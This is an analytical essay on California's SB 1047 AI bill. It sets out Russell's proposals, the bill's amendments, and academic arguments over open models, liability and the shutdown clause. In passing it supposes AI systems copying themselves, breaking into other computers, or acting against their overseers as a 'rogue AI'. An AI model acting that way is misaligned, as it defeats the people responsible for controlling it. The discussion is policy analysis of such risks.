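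Russell told the subcommittee that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce human-level AI, and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. He didn't claim that disaster was imminent, but breakthroughs are hard to predict. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from the atom "moonshine", and the next morning Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it was better to prepare early, even if there turned out to be time to spare.

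Russell acknowledged a difficulty with his principle. Nobody could write a safety criterion that excluded exactly the systems that threaten human survival, and there was no approved design for a safe AI system, as there is for nuclear reactors. He proposed starting with obviously unacceptable behaviours, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, he called these "red lines" and wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross them. He warned that a system could meet this requirement and still be dangerous.

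| | Russell's proposals, 2023 | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Developer proves to a regulator that the system won't cross red lines | Developer certifies its own safety finding under penalty of perjury, or follows a protocol | Developer assesses the risk itself and takes reasonable care |
| **Licensing** | Licences for providers; registration of systems and possibly of large training runs | None | None |
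| **Regulator** | New federal agency able to write rules | Frontier Model Division | Board approves thresholds, audit rules and guidance; Attorney General sues |
| **Systems covered** | All AI systems, for basic safety requirements | Over 10^26 operations, or similar capability | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus costly fine-tunes |
| **Defamation of real people** | A red line | Outside the bill | Outside the bill |
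| **Shutting down copies** | Every copy, including open-source ones, through code that a regulator can activate | Copies in "a person's" custody, control or possession | Only copies the developer controls |

The most important difference between Russell's standard and the enrolled text is how they treat a model whose safety is unknown. Russell's standard would bar the developer from releasing it, while the enrolled text would have allowed release if the developer had taken reasonable care. If a catastrophe followed, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had been careless. The February version was closer to Russell's standard because it included the positive safety determination that CalChamber objected to, but the developer would have made that determination itself, without having to convince a regulator.

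Russell probably saw SB 1047 as a minimum. In August he signed a letter that called it a "first step" and cited its lack of licensing as a point in its favour, a year after he had asked the Senate for licensing. This was more likely advocacy than a change of mind. He and his co-signers were writing to politicians who had heard that the bill was oppressive, and the lack of licensing was a true and useful thing to tell them. He later supported SB 53, which was weaker still and created no new liability for harms. Russell's hopes gave opponents some reason to fear that SB 1047 would lead to licensing.

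### Supporters with other reasons

Most of the September signers had not committed to anything like Russell's position. They told Newsom that they disagreed about which risks were most concerning, and agreed only that the risk of future AI systems enabling mass harm was real. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, signed although he has long argued that language models are much less intelligent than their makers claim. At least five of the signers were law professors, which may help explain why the letter gives more space to liability than to how an AI system could escape human control.

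The three Berkeley professors who signed alongside Russell (Yu, Saxenian and Farid) do not work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Farid is best known for his work on manipulated images, which the bill did not cover. The letter does not attribute its arguments to particular signers, so it does not show whether the three were worried about bioweapons, corporate accountability, or both.

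At the Senate hearing, Harris called voluntary self-regulation "a myth" and asked for laws with "shalls rather than mays". He was testifying about a federal framework proposed by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, and he wanted it to include licensing and registration, liability for AI companies, and provenance, meaning ways for people to tell whether a machine made what they are looking at. Only liability was a central part of SB 1047. Harris had also helped to write two California bills on deepfakes in elections, which were awaiting Newsom's decision at the same time as SB 1047. He and Russell both favoured licensing, but Harris had come to that view by watching a social media company abandon its own policies, and the dangers he described to the senators were mainly fake videos, election disinformation and sexual exploitation.

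Jessica Newman, another of the Berkeley signers, supported SB 53 a year later. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a release from Wiener's office, she said the law would build on companies' voluntary commitments and "produce public information that helps surface signs of threats". SB 1047 would also have produced such information, through published protocols and audit reports. But SB 53 left out liability, the most disputed part of SB 1047, so her statement doesn't show how much she cared about it.

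Anthony Aguirre, a UC Santa Cruz physicist, also runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre (2024) responded to the veto by saying that the bill "simply aimed" to hold the largest companies to commitments they had already made. Wiener had also said the bill codified those commitments. Supporters often made this claim, but it was overstated. The companies had promised to test their models and limit their risks, but not to face lawsuits from the Attorney General or pay for an annual outside audit. Bengio and colleagues were more careful, writing that developers had already committed to "many" of the bill's safety measures.

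### Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks probably had a more direct part in the bill than any of the professors, though his exact role is difficult to determine. He has a doctorate from Berkeley and is the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. Russell signed the centre's 2023 statement on extinction risk and quoted it to the Senate subcommittee.

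The most detailed account of the campaign comes from Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources from his own side. According to Alexander, many of the bill's specifics came from its sponsors. He credits CalCompute to the Economic Security Project, the group behind Economic Security California Action, and believes someone struck a deal to combine its wishes with those of the AI safety groups. He also guesses, reasonably, that the Center for AI Safety supplied technical expertise.

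In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill. He did not name them, but Hendrycks may well have been one. None of these accounts credits Hendrycks with a particular provision, such as the 10^26 threshold or the definition of critical harm, and much of the final text came from the Assembly committee's analysts and industry advice through the June and August amendments.

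His part in the advocacy is better documented. When the Assembly passed the bill, he called the vote "a landmark moment for AI safety" in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, usually spoke for the sponsor on the bill, and stressed the months of talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. The sponsors' release after the veto listed a contact address at the centre for anyone who wanted to interview Russell, Bengio or Lessig.

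Alexander suspects that Hendrycks, who advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety, also deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement of the bill. Hendrycks gave up a stake in an AI company after opponents of the bill called it a conflict of interest. He did not sign the academics' letter.

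## The case against the bill

Most of the Stanford and Berkeley academics who opposed SB 1047 wanted governments to regulate AI in some other way. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, wrote that legislation was critical to safe AI. Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) in July that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. The veto letter's signers said they supported evidence-based rules.

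The opponents' objections to this bill rested on different premises. Li's concern that it would damage university research did not depend on whether AI might soon help a terrorist build a weapon. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thought the danger was remote, a view someone could share even if they found the bill clearly drafted.

### Li's four objections

Li called the bill "well-meaning" but predicted that it would hurt public bodies, universities and what she called "little tech", all of which were already at a disadvantage to the tech giants.

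Fei-Fei Li objected first that the bill would hold a model's original developer responsible, along with the person who misused it. She argued that no developer, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", can predict every use of a model, so developers would become defensive and build less. The bill would have had little direct effect on budding coders, because it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train and very large fine-tunes of them. Her point is stronger for the few companies that would have been covered. When she wrote, the bill would have required them to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harms. Nine days later, Senator Wiener replaced that phrase with the more familiar "reasonable care".

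Her second objection was to the shutdown requirement. Li argued that programmers who build on a model downloaded from another company would be slower to write code and collaborate if they thought somebody might delete the model. She thought this would "devastate" the open-source community, which she credited with innovations from GPS to the internet, although the US military built GPS. By August the bill required developers to shut down only copies they controlled (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

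Her third objection, about universities, depends heavily on the second. Computer science students study open-weight models because their universities can't afford to train anything comparable. Li asked how the country would train the next generation of AI leaders if universities lacked access to these models, and predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, so the harm would have come from companies publishing fewer models.

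She also expected the bill to affect universities more directly in the future, because their models would eventually grow large enough to be covered if governments invested enough in public research. She described the threshold as either a certain amount of computing power or a cost of $100 million, but since June the bill had required both. She asked for more public investment in AI without mentioning CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill would have started to plan. She may have thought it worth little because it depended on money from a later state budget.

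Li was most alarmed that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes. She was right that it left them out, since it covered only mass casualties, very large financial losses and comparably grave harms. But she also wrote that the bill failed to address the issues "it was authored to solve", which were weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. Her article doesn't discuss any of them, so she never argued that catastrophic risk was unreal. A supporter could answer that one bill need not cover everything, and two bills on election deepfakes reached Newsom's desk in the same weeks. Her objection works better as a complaint that legislators had spent months on possible future dangers while people were already suffering from others.

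She ended by offering to work with Wiener on a different law. It would have to support open-source development, set uniform rules and build consumers' confidence. She thought the choice mattered well beyond the state because "as California goes, so goes the rest of the country".

### Open models as research material

Two professors who signed the veto letter explained their opposition in short messages to Newsom about open models. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley predicted in the *Open Letter* that the bill would "kill" the open-source development of models, which he considered essential to AI research, "including work on AI safety". Surya Ganguli of Stanford compared open models with the open software behind the internet, operating systems and computer security, and urged Newsom, "Don't make people scared to develop and release open source models."

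Neither explained the connection with safety research, but it is easy to see. Researchers who use a closed model can usually only send it questions and read the answers, and the company can change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the experiment. With the weights, they can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it, and check years later whether an old result still holds. They can also test how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's safeguards, which would be useful to legislators worried about open models.

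Ganguli's word "scared" suggests a stronger argument than Li's kill switch argument, because it doesn't depend on a misreading of the bill. A company that sells access to a covered model can watch for abuse and cut off customers. If it publishes the weights instead, it can do neither, but under SB 1047 its duties would still have extended to copies that strangers had modified, until those strangers had spent enough on fine-tuning to become developers themselves. Since publishing often earns the company little directly, a cautious lawyer might well advise against it even if the company had a good chance of winning in court.

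The academics who supported the bill accepted part of this argument. They told Newsom that some companies might publish less, but they didn't think this would be bad. The two sides therefore agreed that the bill could reduce publishing, but disagreed about the size of the reduction and how much society would lose.

Gonzalez's message is weaker evidence of what academics independently thought than it looks, because Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, used almost the same sentence in his own message, and an independent researcher used the first half of it. They probably copied each other or worked from a shared draft. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara argued instead that the bill would divert resources from teaching and research at University of California campuses. He did not explain how, and the bill gave a campus no duties as a developer unless it trained a covered model or paid for a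 very large fine-tune of one.

Other critics thought the bill would help the largest companies. Ben Recht of Berkeley, whom Context Fund quotes, expected it to "empower people with more resources" and thought governments were already too lax in enforcing antitrust law. Ng went further in an essay for TIME at the end of August, writing that some companies with closed models had lobbied intensely for regulations to hobble their open-source competitors. That accusation fits SB 1047 poorly, since OpenAI, the best-known seller of closed models, opposed the bill. Recht's argument holds whether or not rich companies wanted the law, because lawyers and auditors would take up a smaller share of their budgets.

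Charities, public bodies and coalitions of researchers might also have had to pay those costs. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, told Fortune that these groups train models too, and that the bill's drafters had misunderstood this. He agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable. Under the final text, such groups would have had duties as developers only if they spent over $100 million on computing for a new model, or over $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one.

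### Regulating uses and leaving the technology alone

Ng gave the fullest version of the argument that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI. He defined a technology as a tool with many uses, and an application as a product built to meet a particular need. A language model is a technology, while a medical device, chatbot or political deepfake made with it is an application.

Ng's main example in TIME was the electric motor. The same motor can go in a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. A government that wants safe blenders sets rules for blenders, and Ng argued that it would be unfair to make the motor's manufacturer pay when somebody builds a bomb, because the manufacturer can't prevent it. He added that a computer maker can't guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to rob a bank, nor a pencil maker that nobody will use a pencil to write illegal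 speech. He concluded that the safety of a general-purpose technology depends much more on how people use it than on the technology itself.

Ng also gave examples of the kind of regulation he wanted. In July 2024 the US Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act against non-consensual deepfake pornography, and in August the Federal Trade Commission acted against fake product reviews, which AI can write in bulk. He wanted California to fund research into harms that people don't yet understand, and then to regulate the applications that cause them.

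Ganguli gave Newsom the same advice, writing "Regulate use cases." HAI's Russell Wald similarly called for rules about AI's effects. He also wanted mandatory incident reporting, which fits this approach because it deals with harms that people have actually experienced. He told The Stanford Daily that consumers would notify companies of their concerns and the companies would keep track of incidents. SB 1047 would instead have sent reports to the Attorney General, and only about incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm.

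Ng's analogies have two weaknesses. By the time his essay appeared, SB 1047 asked developers to take reasonable care, and it did not require them to guarantee anything. Motor manufacturers already owe their customers a similar duty. The analogies also hold only if the technology contributes little to the harm. A motor doesn't teach anyone to build a bomb, but supporters of the bill feared that a model might give an amateur the expertise he lacked. If it did, a better comparison might be a chemical used in both fertiliser and explosives, which governments sometimes control at the point of sale. The bill excluded harms from information that people could reasonably get elsewhere, so it was not meant to cover models that gave a terrorist little or no additional help.

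The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. The harms in Ng's examples appeared first on a small scale, the victims could complain, and legislators could respond. Responding after harms appear would also work for severe ones if minor accidents gave a warning first, but it would work badly if the first serious misuse killed thousands of people. The academics who supported the bill also argued that a terrorist will not obey rules for applications. Ng could reply that a developer can't stop a terrorist either, and that punishing the developer would deprive everyone else of a useful tool.

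A Brookings commentary criticised opponents for misrepresenting the bill, but it treated the objection to regulating models as a genuine disagreement about how to regulate technology. No amendment could have satisfied Ng or Wald on this point, since every version of SB 1047 regulated models.

### Reasonable care in hindsight

Ng also objected to how the bill would work in practice. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), a letter to his readers, criticized a version that still included the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. Ng objected that developers had to describe the critical harms their models might cause or enable, though leading researchers disagreed about what those harms were. Developers also had to install "appropriate" protections against misuse, which researchers disagreed about too, and certify all this under penalty of perjury. Ng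 reported that a senior lawyer in the California government had told him the text was hard to understand.

He also objected to the division's five-person board, which could set standards for developers. He argued that it would be a convenient target for lobbyists, because wealthy companies would press for requirements that were expensive to meet and unpaid open-source contributors could not afford to lobby against them. The August amendments removed the division and the perjury penalty, and Ng wrote in TIME that these changes had made the bill "less bad". The amended bill still included a nine-member board, and a state agency could still change the computing thresholds from 2027 with that board's approval.

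Ng's best argument in the letter still applied after the bill was amended. It concerns a developer that releases a model after taking precautions that everyone involved sincerely believes are reasonable. Several years later, when people know far more about AI, there is a disaster and a jury has to decide whether the precautions were reasonable. In a negligence case the jury should consider only what a sensible developer would have done at the time, but people tend to think a disaster was foreseeable once they know it happened. Ng thought that fear of losing such a case would paralyse many teams.

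The enrolled text gave courts four things to consider, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This comparison raised a different worry for Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology. In his message with the veto letter, he predicted that copying other companies would be the safest legal strategy, that a company trying a better but unfamiliar method would risk a lawsuit, and that safety practice would stop improving.

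The academics who supported the bill had predicted the opposite, that the standard would rise as methods improved. Either outcome was possible. A company could have cited its new method as evidence of rigour, since the rigour of its investigation was another of the four considerations. But the comparison with competitors would have been simpler to explain to a jury, and lawyers tend to prefer the simpler defence.

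Lemley was concerned about the cost of complying with the bill. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, a September 2024 interview, he explained technology companies' fear that regulation would drive startups out of the state or the country. He said Google could set up systems to monitor compliance, but startups would find this much harder. Companies that publish their code would have particular trouble, because they can't track every change other people make or be sure that an "off switch" still works. He acknowledged that the bill's authors had reduced the harm to open source, but still expected "a significant burden".

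Lemley overstated the bill's scope. He said that it would require companies to evaluate "all AI projects" for the risk of catastrophe, and that applying its safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry seemed like overkill. In June, analysts for the California State Assembly had described the bill as covering models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". A poetry-only system would be very unlikely to cost over $100 million to train. The off switch in the final text also applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

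His poetry example makes more sense as a comment on general-purpose models. A covered model would probably have written poems for millions of customers, and its developer would have needed a yearly audit because the model might also help someone attack a power grid. This is a real drawback of regulating the model instead of its use, and Ng made the same point with motors.

### Doubts about the danger

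Of the Stanford critics, Lemley said most directly that the risk itself was exaggerated. He thought people who worried about rogue AI were mostly confusing a system's ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He did accept that some dangers were real, such as autonomous weapons. Wald thought much of the fear around AI was not grounded in fact.

These doubts apply more to the bill's coverage of autonomous crimes than to its coverage of people who deliberately use a model to make a weapon or attack infrastructure. The bill covered autonomous crimes partly because of concern about "rogue AI", meaning a system that acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. But a model doesn't need real intelligence, in Lemley's sense, to give somebody accurate instructions. To argue against covering deliberate misuse, a critic has to show that models add little to what criminals can already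 find out, and Lemley did not make that argument in the interview.

Wald worried that such fears would lead to laws that hinder students' safety research. He based this on his claim, in The Stanford Daily, that universities do most of that research. The bill put its duties on companies, so this harm, too, would have been indirect, most likely through a shortage of open models.

The researchers from University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California who opposed the bill in August objected on more technical grounds. In the statement CalChamber quoted, they criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". They called the bill's public benefits hypothetical and thought its "near-term carve outs" for open-weight models were insufficient. They may have meant that exemptions based on computing costs at the time would protect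 fewer people as models grew.

Context Fund quotes a letter from University of California students and faculty that is very likely the same document. It counts 43 academics in California, 21 academics elsewhere and six people from industry among the signers. They wrote that the bill would use "scientifically unfounded methods" to solve "questionably real problems".

The criticism of the methods deserves more attention than the tone. Testers typically assess a model's capabilities by giving it tasks related to, say, building a weapon and judging how well it does. A model may fail because the testers worded a request badly, then succeed when someone words it better. It may also pass a written test about a laboratory procedure but be no help to a novice doing the work. A developer could therefore complete the assessment that SB 1047 required and wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe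 or that a safe one is dangerous. If such mistakes are common, the law would cost money and give the public false confidence.

Supporters replied that AI companies already ran such tests, but the objection is about what the results mean. Still, unreliable tests don't make a model safe. Stuart Russell also thinks nobody can yet show that advanced systems are safe, and concludes that companies should not release them until somebody can. The two sides could agree about the state of the science and still disagree about whether the developer or the government has to prove its case first.

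### Daniel Ho's more measured position

HAI does not seem to have published an analysis of SB 1047, but one of its senior fellows, the law professor Daniel Ho, testified to two State Senate bodies on 21 February 2024, two weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. HAI published the testimony as *Daniel E. Ho's Testimony Before the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee* (Ho, 2024). The hearing was about how California should approach AI in general, so Ho's testimony doesn't count as opposition to the bill.

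Dan Ho described three problems in his testimony, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law's Dan Ho Testifies Before the California State Senate*. First, AI research had become so expensive that only a handful of private companies were at the frontier, and the field had become more closed and opaque. Second, governments lacked expertise, since fewer than one percent of people with doctorates in AI go into public service. Third, many public agencies depended on very old software. California was one of twelve states whose unemployment systems still used a programming language from 1959. During the pandemic, the share of payments made on time fell from 97 percent to just over 50 percent.

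Ho shared some of the other Stanford critics' scepticism. He asked senators to reject "science fiction images" of machines replacing people, and he argued that fears of generative AI were exaggerated in *If California government wants to use AI, it will have to*, a March 2024 CalMatters article on the state's rules for buying AI. But he did not tell legislators to leave the technology alone.

He said that a government can't govern AI it does not understand, and that this made much of the proposed legislation difficult to carry out. Neither Li nor Ng emphasised this practical problem for SB 1047. Under the enrolled text, a state agency would have written binding audit rules by the start of 2027, and the Attorney General's lawyers would have had to recognise a careless safety protocol. The bill tried to make up for the shortage of expertise by relying on the companies' own assessments and private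 auditors, but someone in government would still have had to judge their work.

His complaint about closed and concentrated research could support either side. Li shared it and wanted to protect open models from the bill. A supporter could reply that SB 1047 would have made the most secretive companies publish their safety protocols and audit reports, and would have protected employees who reported dangers.

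### What each objection was about

The claims about what the law says can be checked against the bill, but the predictions about open models also depend on how companies would have reacted to it. Judging the claims about risk requires evidence about what AI models can do. The claims about who should regulate AI would still be disputed even if everyone agreed on the other two.

| Subject | Claim | Who made it |
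|---|---|---|
| **The law's text** | Developers would pay for other people's misuse | Li, Ng |
| | Developers would need a kill switch for open models | Li, Lemley |
| | The bill ignored bias and deepfakes | Li |
| | Developers could not tell what "reasonable" meant | Ng |
| | Startups would struggle with the cost of compliance | Lemley, reporting companies' concerns |
| **The text and companies' reaction to it** | Companies would publish fewer open models, and university research would suffer | Li, Ganguli, Gonzalez, Ng |
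| **Risk** | People had overstated the risk of rogue AI | Lemley |
| | Much of the fear around AI was not grounded in fact | Wald |
| | Forecasts of AI risk and tests of capability were unscientific | University of California researchers and their co-signers |
| **Who should regulate, and what** | Governments should regulate uses or effects, and not the technology | Ng, Ganguli, Wald |
| | Rules should be national, or ideally global | Lemley |
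| | Governments lack the expertise to govern AI | Ho, about AI legislation in general |

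## Would the bill have harmed open models and university research?

Fei-Fei Li's most concrete prediction was that SB 1047 would cut universities off from the open-weight models they study. The bill could have done this directly, by putting duties on researchers or giving companies a way to switch off models that researchers had downloaded, or indirectly, by discouraging companies from publishing weights. The direct effects can be checked against the bill's wording, but the indirect effect depends on how companies would have behaved.

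### The kill switch

When Li's article appeared on 6 August 2024, the relevant version of the bill was the one the Legislature had amended on 3 July. It defined a full shutdown as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the third mentions control, so someone who read the second by itself could conclude that a company had to be able to stop its model wherever it was running.

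But the same version counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative, so a copy on a student's computer was a derivative. The company had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, and it doesn't control the copies other people download once it has published the weights. Li's reading was wrong, though the bill's wording partly excuses it.

Her criticism was also about two months out of date. The February bill did cover copies in anyone's possession, but by 5 June the California Legislature had limited the duty to computers that the developer or a computing cluster's operator held or controlled, and had exempted copies obtained under a standard licence. Even before those amendments, Wiener had said that the provision applied only to models in the developer's possession, according to *Wiener*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The enrolled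 text removed the remaining doubt by changing the middle item to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

Gary Marcus, who later signed the academics' letter, wrote in an open letter to Li that, as he understood the bill's latest version, the requirement did not apply to open models once they were out of the original developer's control. He also objected that companies able to spend $100 million on training were "not exactly 'little-tech'", and that Li had offered no alternative for dealing with mass-casualty risks.

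Marcus made the bill sound milder than it was. He wrote that developers only had to implement "reasonable safeguards", but the 3 July version also required them to identify tests that would provide "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk.

Bengio replied to Li in *Fortune* on 15 August, writing that legislators had limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control specifically so that open-source developers could comply. *Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange the article, so Bengio was not a neutral commentator, but the bill's text supports him on this point.

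Li was not the only person to misread the clause. A letter to Wiener that month, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time". Developers can already do that to products that depend on their servers, and the bill would not have given them the same power over downloaded models. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* made a fairer complaint, because it addressed an earlier version of the bill that still covered models of "similar performance". Legislators had changed that version by 5 June.

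The 3 July version also allowed courts to order a developer to shut down or delete a model that had caused harm or threatened public safety. This again covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill would no longer name shutdown and deletion as remedies. Courts could still have granted "any other relief" they thought appropriate, but an order to the developer would not have erased copies on other people's computers.

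One clause did apply to models that other people were running. It required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers, but only those using enough computing to train a covered model, so a professor renting a few chips for a week would not have triggered it. Cloud companies can already cut off their customers.

### Four cases

A researcher's legal position would have depended on whether the researcher was a "developer", which for fine-tuning depended on both the money spent and the computation used. The examples use a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, based on the bill's figures. Actual prices vary with the chips and how efficiently engineers use them, and they tend to fall over time. In the table, "the publisher" is the company that trained the original model and published its weights.

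| Case | What the researchers or firm would have owed | Whom the Attorney General could have sued for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Student experimenting on a downloaded covered model** | Nothing | The publisher |
| **University lab fine-tuning one for $2 million** | Nothing | The publisher |
| **Startup fine-tuning one for $12 million** | Nothing below 3×10^25 operations; a developer's full duties from there up | The publisher below that line; the startup above it |
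| **Public consortium training a $150 million model** | A developer's full duties, if the model took more than 10^26 operations and the consortium was a "person" | The consortium or its private members; possibly nobody if every member was public |

Suppose a doctoral student downloads a covered model, removes its safeguards to see how easily they come off, and publishes the results. The bill counted removing safeguards as a "post-training modification" but put no duty on the person who did it, so the student would not have needed a safety protocol, an auditor or a shutdown plan. The model's publisher would have had to consider, before release, that people would make such modifications. The bill did not limit other laws, so those would still have applied to the student.

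The bill would not have covered the university's own computers either. A cluster fast enough to come under the bill would have needed roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the type of arithmetic, and university clusters were far smaller.

Under the enrolled text, a lab that spent $2 million on fine-tuning would not have been a developer, regardless of how many computing operations it used. Calvin emphasised that no agency could change the $10 million threshold. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned summary of the amended bill, also lists no obligations for anyone who spends less than that on fine-tuning.

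Li did not have that guarantee when she wrote, because the 3 July version set no dollar threshold for fine-tuning, only one of 3×10^25 operations. Two million dollars would have bought that much computation only if prices had fallen to about a fifteenth of the example price, so the lab would have been under the threshold at first. But from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the threshold, and a university would have had to trust the division not to lower it too far. This was a reasonable worry about the July bill, and a better one than the worry about the kill switch.

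The publisher's position was less clear because a drafting gap left cheap fine-tunes out of the bill's definition of a derivative. If the lab's version had helped someone cause a catastrophe, the publisher's lawyers would have pointed to that gap.

The startup's $12 million budget would have passed the dollar test, but the bill also required it to use at least 3×10^25 operations. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, lists this condition among the details that short summaries leave out. At the example price, $12 million buys 1.2×10^25 operations, less than half the required amount. The startup would have had no obligations under the bill, and its model would have remained the publisher's responsibility.

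The startup would have become a developer only if computation cost it $40 million or less per 10^26 operations, which could easily have happened a few years after the publisher trained the original. It would then have had to meet every requirement from the written protocol to the annual audit, a real expense for a company with a $12 million computing budget.

The possible fine is harder to work out because the bill does not make clear which training costs count. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing "used to train the covered model". If that meant only the startup's fine-tuning, the maximum was $1.2 million. If it also included the training of the original model, which must have cost more than $100 million, the maximum was more than $11 million, nearly as much as the startup had spent.

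Calvin explained another protection for firms like this one. The publisher may have fine-tuned its model by an unknown amount before releasing it, and the August amendments made clear that this work did not count towards the startup's total.

The consortium is the case closest to Li's prediction that university models would eventually cross the threshold if governments invested enough in public research. At the example price, $150 million of computing buys 1.5×10^26 operations, so its model would have been a covered model. Subsidised computing would not have exempted it, because the bill valued computation at average cloud prices, not at what the researchers paid. If the $150 million had also included salaries and data, the model might have fallen below the $100 million threshold.

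A public consortium might not have counted as a developer at all. A developer had to be a "person", and the bill's list of persons, which includes companies, corporations and associations, ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" suggests that everything on the list is nongovernmental, so a consortium of Berkeley, other University of California campuses and a national laboratory could have argued that the bill did not apply to it. Opposing lawyers would have pointed out that the university's governing body, the Regents, is legally a corporation.

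Stanford is private, so it could not have made that argument. If it had joined the consortium, the Attorney General might have sued it as a member of a "group of persons acting in concert". Li's concern therefore applied more strongly to Stanford, her own university, than to Berkeley.

The definition of "person" was the same on 3 July as in the enrolled text. If the consortium counted as a "person", it would have had the same obligations as a company, including an annual statement signed by its chief technology officer or "a more senior corporate officer". A group of universities may not have either officer. The maximum fines for violations that caused harm or threatened public safety would have been $15 million for the first and $45 million for later ones.

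Li was right that a public programme could have crossed the bill's threshold, but it would have needed a lot of money. In January 2023 a federal task force on which she served proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for academics. A single $150 million training run would have used about a third of an average year's budget for a programme meant to serve many researchers. Any consortium that could raise that much for one model could probably also pay for an auditor. A model's danger to the public seems unlikely to depend on whether a university or a company trained it, and Li did not argue that it would.

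### Why a company might stop publishing

None of this addresses the claim that the bill would have harmed researchers indirectly, by leaving them fewer models to study even though it placed no duties on them. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the fear was that companies such as Meta would close off their models to reduce their liability, leaving nothing for startups and others that could not train a model from scratch.

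Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open software and open models, made this objection in detail on 8 August, two days after Li's article. They wrote to Wiener that they supported his goals but that the bill needed significant changes. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains open models.

Their main complaint was that the bill made developers responsible for things they could not control. A company that makes a word processor, they wrote, can't give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The analogy fits the bill poorly, since a ransom note is nowhere near a critical harm, but the drafting problem was real. The 3 July version required a developer to name, before training, the test results that would provide reasonable assurance about both the model and its derivatives. Anyone could make a derivative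 of an open model, for any purpose and with any data, so it was hard to say what result would be good enough.

The organisations also considered "reasonable assurance" open-ended, because the bill explained only what it did *not* mean. They thought the definition of an open-source model was too narrow, since many developers publish weights with some restrictions on use. They expected startups and academic institutions to exceed the computing threshold soon, overlooking the $100 million floor already in the bill. But they praised the plan for CalCompute.

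The August amendments dealt with much of this. Legislators changed the standard to "reasonable care", removed the definition of open-source models, and let developers record their specific tests before release instead of before training. In a small loss for open-source developers, they also dropped the Frontier Model Division and the July version's planned advisory committee on open-source AI, which would have advised on incentives such as tax credits for developers of open models that the bill did not cover.

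Some less conspicuous changes of wording mattered more to a company thinking about publishing its weights:

- On 3 July, the bill banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model or derivative "can cause or enable" a critical harm. In the enrolled text this became "will cause or materially enable". Almost any powerful model *can* enable harm in some conceivable way, so the earlier wording was much harder to satisfy.
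- The enrolled text excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. According to Calvin, a company would not be liable if a criminal could "just as easily" have built a dangerous model from scratch.
- It also narrowed the exception for public information. The information had to be reasonably accessible to an ordinary person, and not only to experts who could piece it together from obscure papers.

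Calvin's example is less reassuring than it sounds, because hardly any criminal could spend over $100 million to build a covered model from scratch. In practice, the comparison would usually have been with other models the criminal could download. But the bill did not count information as public if people could get it only from another covered model. Suppose a company published a covered model that gave dangerous instructions previously available only from another company's published covered model. The second company to publish could not have relied on the exception for public information. It would have had to argue that its release made no difference because the criminal would have used the first model anyway.

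Even after the amendments, the publisher of a covered model would have carried some legal risk for what strangers did with it. The academics who supported the bill argued that this risk would lead a company to hold a model back only if it thought a catastrophe too likely. Their reasoning is much more convincing for a company that sells access than for one that gives its weights away.

In the earlier example, a company that expected to earn $1 billion from a model would hold it back if it put the chance of a $50 billion liability above 2 percent. Suppose publishing the model's weights would be worth $20 million to the same company in reputation, recruitment and outside improvements. It would keep the weights private if it thought publishing would raise the chance of that liability by more than 0.04 percentage points, and very few legal departments could honestly promise a smaller increase.

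Most of the benefit of an open model goes to the people who download it, including universities, and the publisher can't charge them for it. If the publisher has to pay for the harm but doesn't receive the benefit, it will publish too little. This is probably the best economic argument against the bill's treatment of open models.

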